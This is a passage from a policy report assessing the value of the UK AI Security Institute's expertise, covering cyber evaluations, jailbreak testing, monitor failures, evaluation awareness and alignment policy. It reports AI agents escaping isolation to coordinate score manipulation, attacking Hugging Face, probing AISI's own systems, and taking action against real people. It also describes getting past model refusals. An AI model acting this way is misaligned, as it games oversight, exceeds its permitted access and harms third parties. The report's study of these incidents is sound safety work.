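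Other conditions made the task harder than many real attacks. The simulated company had no forgotten old servers and no careless employees to trick. AISI also thought a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results.

The comparison with an older model is more informative than the perfect scores. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the flaws in the range were not enough to make it easy. A real company's chances against GPT-6.2 Astra are uncertain, but they were clearly worse than against GPT-5.6 Sol.

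### What officials did with the results

In April AISI's findings led mainly to familiar advice that would have been sound in any year. The institute told organisations to install updates, control access and keep good logs, and referred them to an NCSC scheme for basic protection.

A stronger reaction came in June, when the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. AISI later wrote that the jumps it had observed in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had prompted international warnings, but the agencies had other reasons for concern. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as so dangerous that it needed an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics thought the company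 was exaggerating. AISI, which was not selling the model, contributed its own measurement of the model's capabilities.

British officials also began to use the models for defence. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) cites AISI's evaluations as evidence of how fast models were improving, but warns that tests in artificial environments reveal only a limited amount about the real world. A joint unit of the two bodies therefore tried frontier models in the government's own cyber defence, with AISI's help. In a similar two-week exercise on a test copy of its research platform, AISI found and fixed several real faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Though small, these steps changed what the government did, and they drew on staff who already knew how to get good work out of the models.

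AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, and the NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. This is the clearest case of a test leading to official action, but the NCSC was already moving in that direction. Four weeks earlier its chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, as Alexander Martin reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). AISI's result gave the agency a better argument for a warning it would probably have repeated anyway, and no organisation has to follow the advice.

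Real attacks lagged behind the test scores for several months. In September the same reporter noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but attacks had not increased comparably. By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. It blamed the combination of freely available attack software with illegally resold access to models and cheap, capable open models. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

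### How long before anyone can download it

The open models in that warning are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Their developers cannot withdraw them, see how people use them or cut off criminals. If alignment is easy, the most important forecast a state can make about misuse may be how soon a dangerous ability will reach an open-weight model, because after that, its developer cannot prevent misuse, however good its intentions.

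In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of the gap between open-weight and frontier models on cyber tasks, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave the models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each, and then ran them on a cyber range called The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the range it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. So AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

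The upper figure is weaker evidence because AISI based it on only a few cyber ranges, where a model may stall because it plans poorly over long periods, not because it lacks hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

Price also matters to criminals. A full-length run on the range cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was much less capable on the range, but a gang could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude. Safeguards barely slowed the testers, who got past refusals from DeepSeek's model by asking again a few times.

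AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match the big jumps of that spring. By December it had results for one of those jumps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new and better-protected ranges, although neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot published the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out. Anyone could then download a model that performed similarly on those ranges to one Washington had considered dangerous enough for export controls in June.

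Moonshot had said that it cut hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). AISI's test can't show how good the model would have been at hacking without the cut, but it shows that the model still had a great deal of skill. A government that relied on the company's statement could have been badly misled.

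If the same gap holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, an open-weight model of similar skill would appear between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. This forecast extrapolates from a handful of models, but it gives defence planners a deadline. So far the British government has mostly used the estimate to reinforce the NCSC's general advice. It has not announced a programme to protect particular systems before a particular date, which would be the obvious use for such a forecast.

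### Judging Chinese models and buying AI

The US center has concentrated its published assessments on Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V3.1 in 2025 and then Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out that November. CAISI, as the center then called itself, found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's and still behind the leading American models. The finding helped officials decide how worried to be about Chinese competition.

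The assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how quickly a standing team can work. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and the US center tested it together, and CAISI (2026) published their findings on 23 July, when the model was still available only through its operators.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. The best models ran their own code on the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers called the results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could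 run. Kimi K3's overall score is based only on the browser test.

A government could use findings like these in two ways. Its network defenders learn that another model able to attack a weakly protected company will soon be free to download. Its software buyers learn something about the model's quality and security, which matters because an office that wants a model to sort benefit claims will be tempted by a Chinese one at a fraction of the American price. If alignment is easy, the model would sort the claims as the office asked, but an outsider might still be able to hijack it with instructions hidden in a claim form. Tests of attacking skill do not measure that risk, so the office needs someone who can design a test that does.

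Decisions that either government made because of these assessments are hard to find. The US center's agreement with the General Services Administration could allow its work to influence government purchasing, but neither that agreement nor the published assessments identify a contract that an agency refused or changed as a result. The US assessments may have served a political purpose as much as a practical one, since the center kept publishing unflattering comparisons of Chinese models after the White House had stopped the center's reports on American ones.

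### Biology and persuasion

The public evidence on biological weapons is thinner. According to Greenberg's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help untrained people succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. The second finding is more worrying because lack of practical skill has been one of the obstacles to making these weapons. Judging how much a particular model lowers that obstacle may require secret knowledge.

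AISI also tests the safeguards meant to stop such misuse by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. Its testers needed minutes to find one in one generation of models and several hours in the next, about 40 times as long. They still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested. AISI deserves part of the credit for the improvement because it works with the companies on these weaknesses, but the companies also had their own reasons to improve, and nobody has measured how much the institute contributed. Here state expertise changed companies' products rather than government policy, and the benefit is limited to models that a company controls.

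AISI has run large-scale experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive and published them in *Science*. An obedient system that could change people's minds would work equally well for a charity and a foreign intelligence service. But participants in an experiment are easier to reach than voters, who can close the chat, so these studies are better evidence of how AI can affect willing listeners than of how it would affect an election.

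It is hard to name anything a government has done in response to this research. The NCSC can turn a finding about computer attacks into advice the same afternoon. No British agency is responsible for doing the same with findings about persuasion, and ministers may hesitate to assign that job, having told AISI in 2025 to stay out of questions of free speech.

### Whether existing agencies and private testers would be enough

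A sceptic could accept all these dangers and still see no need for an institute, because countries already have agencies that deal with hackers and poisoners. The NCSC employs incident handlers and data scientists, and its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* projects AI-enabled threats as far as 2028. Private groups also test AI models.

Private groups have published good results that a ministry with no institute could have read for free. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found nearly the same gap as AISI by a different method. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported that the model succeeded in every network attack simulation and every exercise in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security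 Benchmarks* found that the Chinese model could solve some long attack scenarios that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025.

The usual reply is that existing agencies lack the skills and that nobody outside the companies has early access. The first point is partly right. The NCSC knows networks well enough to review the design of Zero Energy, but it relied on AISI to find out what a new model could do to a network. Running such a test properly takes some experience. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress on its ranges up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), so an inexperienced tester who stopped much earlier would have thought the model far less dangerous. But a government could teach this skill to an existing agency or hire a dozen people who have it.

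Early access to models is a weaker argument for state expertise than it sounds, at least in the best-documented case. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, less than a week before its launch. At launch, OpenAI rated the model "Critical", its highest danger rating, which it uses for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The NCSC issued its advice about two weeks after the launch. AISI's results supported the rating, but OpenAI had already made it public. Early access gave officials a few days' notice, and there is no sign that they used those days to protect anything.

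Independent confirmation is worth more than the head start. A company may exaggerate a danger to advertise its product or play it down to protect a launch, and private testers can disagree with a state body. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", whereas AISI saw the same model break into a hardened network in every run that finished. The targets differed, and AISI's had the faulty router, so both findings may be correct. A minister would have needed both to get a balanced picture, and someone on staff to explain why they differed.

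| Job | Who could do it without an institute | What the government would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Judging threats from computer attacks | The NCSC, using private tests and the companies' own ratings | An independent check on unreleased models |
| Directing defence | The NCSC | Very little |
| Buying AI systems | Purchasing and security officials, with hired testers | Some practical experience of the models |
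| Assessing foreign open-weight models | Epoch AI, Irregular and similar groups | Speed, and tests that fit officials' questions |
| Biological misuse and persuasion | Several agencies, none with the whole job | Most of the government's own testing |

If alignment is easy, a government that closed its institute and kept no AI specialists might still retain perhaps half of the value of state expertise, mostly in computer security, where the existing agency is strong and private testing is plentiful. If it moved the specialists into the agencies that already handle each threat, it might keep three-quarters. These fractions are judgements from the record of 2026, and nobody has measured them. On the illustrative scale that gave state capacity 4 points if alignment is easy, a separate institute would add only about 1 point over placing the specialists in other agencies. Most of that point would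 come from sharing a small group of people who know how to test frontier models, since chemists, network defenders and election officials would otherwise each have to recruit their own.

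## What state expertise is worth if alignment is difficult

If alignment is difficult, a government's experts have to find out whether AI systems do what their developers want, a question that hardly arises if alignment is easy. If the difficulty is intermediate, the faults can be fixed, provided someone looks for them early and funds the research. If alignment is very hard, the fixes fail, and experts can help only by getting the state to slow or stop development before it is too late.

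### Testing models and checking companies' claims

AISI looks for misbehaviour in the records of its own tests, partly with an automated monitor that searches for cheating. AISI compared the monitor's results with cases that people had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as a minimum because the monitor may miss some cheating. In the most striking case, AISI had set up a hacking test wrongly, so that no model could solve it. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the open internet, trying to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

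In August 2026 AISI reported a more serious incident, in which agents in a cyber test had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It was ready to resume most testing by 1 October. The people who saw the problem could stop the tests without asking a minister or a company.

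AISI also tests the tools that developers use to supervise their models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes as it works. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor on records that contained known safety violations. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it missed 19% of the violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's chain of thought. The monitor may have done worse with the chain of thought because it accepted excuses in the reasoning, but this is a guess. In an intermediate world, the result is valuable because every developer that relies on this method can check its own monitors for the same weakness.

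Public experts can also check what companies say about their safety work. When the British government founded the institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed that developers' own safety research had "no common standard in quality or consistency". AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it runs fixed tests, monitors models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. An outsider cannot tell from this description alone whether the monitoring covers every model or whether anyone reads the alerts.

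ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of a letter from AISI to the prime minister, gives figures for Anthropic's internal platform, where about 30,000 AI agents work at once. An automated system flagged around 100,000 records of their work, and people looked at about 50. This may be a sensible use of people's time if other software picked out the 50 worst cases, but serious cases could go unread if that software has the same blind spots as GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone has to examine the selection process to find out, and AISI can do so only as far as Anthropic agrees.

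### The Alignment Project

AISI also funds outside alignment research through the Alignment Project, which it launched in summer 2025. The first grants, worth £27 million in total, went to 60 projects in eight countries. British ministers announced them on 20 February 2026 at an AI summit in India, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

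| Kind of funder | Funders |
|---|---|
| Governments and public research bodies | AISI, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA |
| AI and cloud companies | OpenAI (£5.6 million), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic |
| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

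Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000, enough to pay one of AISI's most senior researchers for about three years, or a comparable person at a leading AI company for perhaps one. AISI's *The Alignment Project* says recipients can also get cloud computing and paid access to models, which most academics could not afford, and regular advice from AISI's own alignment researchers. The fund is open to many disciplines, from computer science to cognitive science. Its advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the neuroscientist Marcelo Mattar.

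The case for public money is that companies have good reason to pay for research that improves their next model, but much less reason to pay for theory that may take ten years to be useful, or for work that might show their main method cannot succeed. Expertise and research spending also support each other in the fund, since grant holders can debate their ideas with AISI's experienced specialists.

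The fund may not be independent of the AI industry. OpenAI alone supplied about a fifth of the money, and three other contributors sell AI models or the computing power to run them. The research can still be valuable, but a project that embarrassed these companies would be a good test of the fund's independence. It is also unclear how much of this work would have gone ahead without AISI, since several of the philanthropies already paid for AI safety research.

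The amount is small compared with what the industry spends. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn asked whether spending on safety could keep pace with the industry's growth. In February the government promised a second round of Alignment Project grants for the summer of 2026, but AISI now says on its website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it may offer other academic grants. AISI describes the awards and the support on offer there but reports no findings. This does not mean the project has failed, since the first grants are less than a year old, but nobody can yet point to an alignment problem that it has solved.

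### How expertise could help in a hard world

In a hard world, better tests and more grants would not produce a method that works in time. Expertise would then have to help through a chain of events. Experts see that the methods are failing, ministers believe them, and the state acts while there is still time. The chance that the whole chain holds is

*P*(experts see) × *P*(ministers believe, if experts see) × *P*(the state acts in time, if ministers believe).

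If three links each have a 70% chance of holding, all three hold only about a third of the time. The chance of success also can't be higher than the chance that the weakest link holds. If the state has a 10% chance of acting in time, the chance of failure is 90% even with perfect experts and ministers who trust them.

### Whether experts can see the methods failing

Evaluation awareness is the main threat to the first link. AISI found in its December 2026 study of monitoring that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra was 85%, although the testers had tried to disguise their tests, as ai-monitor notes.

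Suppose that testers give the hospital system from the start of this report 1,000 invented waiting lists, and it never drops a difficult case. If it treats the tests like real work, a standard statistical rule lets the testers be 95% confident that it would drop one less than about 0.3% of the time. Now suppose that it identifies 960 of the runs as possible tests, and always behaves well when it does. Those runs give no evidence about how it would behave in a real hospital. With only the other 40 runs to go on, the same perfect score means the system could be dropping up to about 7% of difficult cases, or one in 14.

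This is close to the worst case but not quite, because a model can suspect a test without behaving differently, just as an honest person may notice an inspector and carry on as before. Testers can look for a difference by comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, but few Mythos 5.2 runs are of the second kind. The two groups may also not be cleanly separated, because a model can take account of a suspicion without writing it down, and new models increasingly solve complex tasks without visible reasoning.

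Testers can still learn a good deal from a failed test. If a model misbehaves when it suspects it is being watched, they have little reason to expect better behavior when it thinks it isn't. Evaluation awareness therefore mostly makes passed tests weaker evidence of safety, and a government that relies on them may wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

Testers can make the simulated world more convincing. AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to supply realistic data and tool responses, since inconsistencies can reveal that a model is being tested. But each new model may detect smaller flaws, so testers have to keep improving the simulation for it to remain as convincing. The alternative is to watch models in real use, where there is no test to recognise, but this depends on monitors that work.

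AISI has been tracking whether the foundations of oversight will erode. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues predicted in *Loss of Oversight* that they probably would unless someone intervened, drawing on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities. By December, AISI had measurements from its own pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

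AISI's experts predicted the direction correctly but underestimated the speed. They also noticed that their tests were becoming less reliable, and published that finding. A ministry without such experts might have read a perfect score as good news. But AISI learned only that it can no longer tell whether some models are safe, not that they are dangerous. If alignment is difficult, experts may have no stronger evidence to give a minister until the damage is visible to everyone.

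### The letter to Andy Burnham

The journalist Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham shortly before he became prime minister. By the autumn, MPs were pressing him on it. After Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would threaten the human species within ten years at more than 10%, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

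On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for making a model act consistently as its developers intend, and "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. The government published the four-page letter on GOV.UK the next day.

Much of the directors' concern was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. They reported Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, each researcher was directing almost six eight-hour days of AI agents' work every working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. They also cited METR's estimate that models were improving about twice as fast as before. The directors warned that AI development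 could speed up and pass to AI systems just as people become less able to monitor them. They believed that capabilities could advance faster than oversight on the present course, but wrote that they "remain highly uncertain".

AISI had previously been more reserved. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In the letter, the directors went beyond test results and told the prime minister where they thought events were heading.

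Burnham appears to have believed them. He asked AISI to publish the letter, and the same afternoon he told a committee of senior MPs that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". In a few months AI had gone from a side issue to something he wanted at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

It is harder to say how much of this AISI caused. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes Burnham's view to conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham thought attackers had used AI to carry out, had also just shown him what was at stake. Several of the letter's most alarming figures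 came from the companies or METR. AISI contributed its own test results and a judgement that a prime minister can quote more safely than a warning from Amodei, because AISI's staff have no product to sell.

The second link therefore held in Britain, at least on this occasion. The directors got the prime minister's attention without needing to be certain. But Burnham had not yet had to make any serious sacrifice to follow their advice, and it is easy to keep believing advice until it requires one.

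### What Burnham proposed

Burnham wants governments to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

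The compact came with several other measures, some of which the government had already planned.

| Measure | Content | Limits on developers of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Agreement on the four guardrails during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | None unless countries turn it into law |
| International standards | AISI to publish details before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14–15 December | None; they are for discussion |
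| AI Cabinet Committee | Ministers, with Burnham in the chair | None |
| Budget | Another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils | None |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services must report serious attacks within 24 hours | None on how they train or use models |

Burnham also asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. None of these measures would require a company to slow down. They may still strengthen the third link, because the new committee could help the government act faster and AISI's standards could give negotiators something specific to debate.

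Taken literally, the first guardrail is far stricter than it sounds. If nobody knows how to ensure that a model acts as its developers intend, no developer can honestly promise to meet it. If alignment is moderately difficult, the guardrail is a research goal, and governments could ask for steady progress toward it. If alignment is so hard that nobody can reach that goal, a serious commitment would mean not building the most capable systems. Burnham has not said which of these commitments he means. Vague wording will make the compact easier for other countries to sign but less useful if alignment turns out to be hard.

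Time is the other difficulty. Burnham hopes to reach a G20 agreement during 2027, but it would be a political promise with no legal force. Anthropic's estimate of the share of research that AI leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months of 2026. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, said the worry that "keeps me up at night" is this mismatch between the speed of the technology and the speed of governments.

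ai-monitor objects that rules applying when a product reaches the market also come too late for a model used mainly to build its successor inside the company.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how the chain works under pressure. OpenAI was running many AI agents in a cybersecurity test, supposedly isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board and spent five days coordinating attempts to manipulate their own scores. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

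The agents seem to have had no larger plan. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Martin's scale predicts this pattern at intermediate levels of difficulty, where training that rewards high scores produces systems that pursue them. A developer can study such a failure and try to fix it. If alignment is harder than that, the next failure might be more competent and better hidden.

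The best public account of the agents' behaviour therefore came from METR, a charity. METR has no legal power to demand a company's records, so it could investigate only with OpenAI's cooperation and on terms OpenAI accepted. By contrast, a government investigator can seize the flight recorder after an air crash without the airline's consent.

Public bodies mostly responded after OpenAI and METR had explained what happened. On 4 September the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee gave the AI minister two weeks to say what the incident meant for Britain's approach to AI safety and how confident the government was in developers' pre-release testing. The minister mentioned the summer's incidents in his statement to Parliament three days later, and in October American agencies issued voluntary guidance on rogue agents. California went furthest by suing OpenAI on 16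 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A court could make the company pay or change its practices, but only long after the attack.

State experts did not detect the break-in and could hardly have done so, because it happened during OpenAI's own work. A faster route to the prime minister would not have helped either, because the agents needed five days and the first formal questions from Parliament came in September. To shorten that delay, a government would need to hear about incidents within hours, have a right to the records, and have staff who can understand them, as AISI already does.

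### Testing without the power to stop anything

One objection is that this expertise is too weak to help if alignment is difficult. If AISI's directors became convinced that a company was about to train an uncontrollable system, they could write another letter and the prime minister could telephone the company. But Britain has no law designed to make the company stop if it refused.

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work as invaluable, but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public body and the company disagree about a risk. It wanted ministers to have the power to restrict or halt a model's use. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, responded to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier models. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026)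 urged governments to make companies limit recursive self-improvement immediately. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

The usual reply is that no government will use its power to stop a frontier company without evidence it trusts. Stopping one would cost investors a lot of money and might let a rival country take the lead. A minister who ordered it based on campaigners' claims would face lawsuits and furious colleagues, and would struggle to persuade other governments to follow. British regulation gives this reply some support. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules relied on hypothetical AI abilities, and that the case became much stronger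 once Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown software flaws. In that instance, though, the evidence came from a company.

As a general claim, however, the reply is wrong. The Trump administration's order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June apparently owed little to its own testers. Governments do use power without good evidence when they are frightened, but they are then more likely to pick the wrong target and to reverse the decision once the fright passes. If alignment is difficult, a halt would have to last for years and include other countries. Evidence that outsiders accept matters more for keeping such a halt in place than for starting it.

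The law also determines what a government can do with inconclusive evidence, which is the kind that evaluation awareness produces. If the state may intervene only when it can show that a model is dangerous, it can't stop a company from releasing a model that passes every test while suspecting that it is being tested. If the developer must instead show that the model is safe, those results are not enough, and the release has to wait. The Commons committee listed the absence of safety evidence before release among its ten gaps. If alignment is difficult, closing that gap would make AISI more useful than a better test would.

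If alignment is easy, such a rule would make the public wait longer for useful products, because harmless models can also suspect that they are being tested. Britain would also have trouble enforcing it because, as the committee acknowledges, most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. That is why the employees addressed their letter to Washington and Burnham is seeking an international agreement.

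Both sides of the argument describe steps in the same process. In the illustration below, which uses invented figures, expertise raises the chance that someone sees the danger from 20% to 60%, and the chance that ministers then believe the danger is real from 40% to 70%. Legal powers and international agreements raise the chance of timely action from 10% to 50%.

| | No powers or agreements | Powers and agreements |
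|---|---|---|
| No state expertise | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.8% | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4% |
| State expertise | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 4.2% | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21% |

Investing in either capacity or groundwork for a halt alone leaves the chance of success at about 4%, while investing in both raises it to 21%. The earlier calculation treated them as alternative uses of the same money and assumed that capacity was worth 3 points in a hard world whatever else the government did. If the chain is the right way to think about a hard world, the value of capacity there depends on whether the government can act on what it learns. An institute would be worth much less than 3 points if its government had no means of acting on its warnings, and could be worth considerably more if the country had prepared to stop.

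## How state expertise could do harm

An institute that can only warn may help little if alignment is hard, and it could also do serious damage, so building one is not clearly a safe choice. People might read a passed test as a guarantee, or the companies an institute depends on might get it to soften its findings. Politicians might misuse those findings or decide who gets new models based on their own interests. A state that understands AI better might also push harder to develop it.

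### When a passed test looks like a certificate

Suppose an institute tests a model for three days and finds nothing serious, and the company mentions the test at launch. A hospital manager takes this as official approval and skips a trial the hospital would otherwise have run. If the institute missed a fault, the hospital has lost a chance to catch it.

Whether an institute's tests do more harm than good depends on how many faults they catch and how much everyone else relaxes their own precautions. In this invented example, 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous. Without an institute, other precautions, such as companies' own checks and customers' caution, stop 60% of the dangerous models, so 4 get through. With an institute, the number that gets through depends on how many of the dangerous models its tests miss are still stopped by those other precautions.

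| | Others still stop 60% | Others stop 40% | Others stop 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute catches half | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Institute catches a tenth | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

If other people's precautions slip to 40%, an institute with a good test still leaves the public safer than having no institute, but one with a poor test leaves it less safe. Tests catch less as alignment gets harder, partly because models can detect that they are being tested, so false reassurance does the most harm when alignment is hard.

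Companies cite government tests in their own defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), its response to the June export controls, named the US government and AISI among the testers who had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic wrote that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any model at present, and it did not claim that anyone had certified Fable. A hurried customer could easily miss that qualification and remember only that two governments had tested the model.

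AISI has always said that it does not certify models. Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, explained in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that "the science of evaluations is not strong enough" to rule out every risk. Irving thought some of the necessary experiments could happen only inside the companies. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British group that studies the social effects of AI, called common test methods easy to manipulate, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*.

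There is no known case of a company or public body dropping a precaution because AISI had tested a model, but such a case would be hard to spot because AISI often keeps its results private. Its test of Google's Gemini Ultra found no significant new risks, according to two of TIME's sources, but the public did not know about the test until the magazine reported it. When a model passes a private test, the result can reassure a company or a minister, while outsiders cannot point out how little the test covered.

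### Dependence on the companies

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Influence alone is not capture, since officials need some of what companies know. AISI is not a regulator, but something similar could happen to it. It relies on companies for access to unreleased models and recruits from their staff, so its managers have reason not to anger the companies. They might drop an awkward test or tone down a report, and ministers would then think a model is safer than the testers do.

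The best evidence comes from a negotiation in 2023. After companies promised Britain "early or priority access", officials asked for the models' weights, the internal values that a developer adjusts in training. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then want it too. Officials dropped the request once they realised that a chat interface was enough for the tests they had planned. According to TIME, they privately conceded that asking had been a mistake, and thought it far more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to press them and risk losing access.

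That is weak evidence of capture, because the officials had a good technical reason to give way. They also got the companies to agree not to keep logs of AISI's tests, which made it harder for the companies to adjust a model to pass them. But in early 2025 AISI still had neither the access nor the right expertise to search model weights for dangers, which matters most when a model's good behaviour may be misleading. Irving said the institute would ask again if it needed to, but admitted that a voluntary system makes it hard not to care about good relations.

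*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can happen without corruption, because officials who know less than a company find it hard not to defer to it. This argument counts more against a ministry without experts than against an institute, and Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government as a remedy.

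In a study based on 17 interviews about American AI policy in early 2024, most of the experts did not think that industry had captured that policy, though many worried about industry's influence. Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials discuss. If companies did this to a safety institute, they would influence which dangers it tests for. Every individual result could still be honest, so this influence would be harder to notice than a softened report.

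Large technology companies were asking Congress to write the American institute into law, and National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) accuses them of choosing their own regulator to hold back competitors. But the institute cannot fine or block anyone, so it could do little to a small competitor unless Congress gave it new powers.

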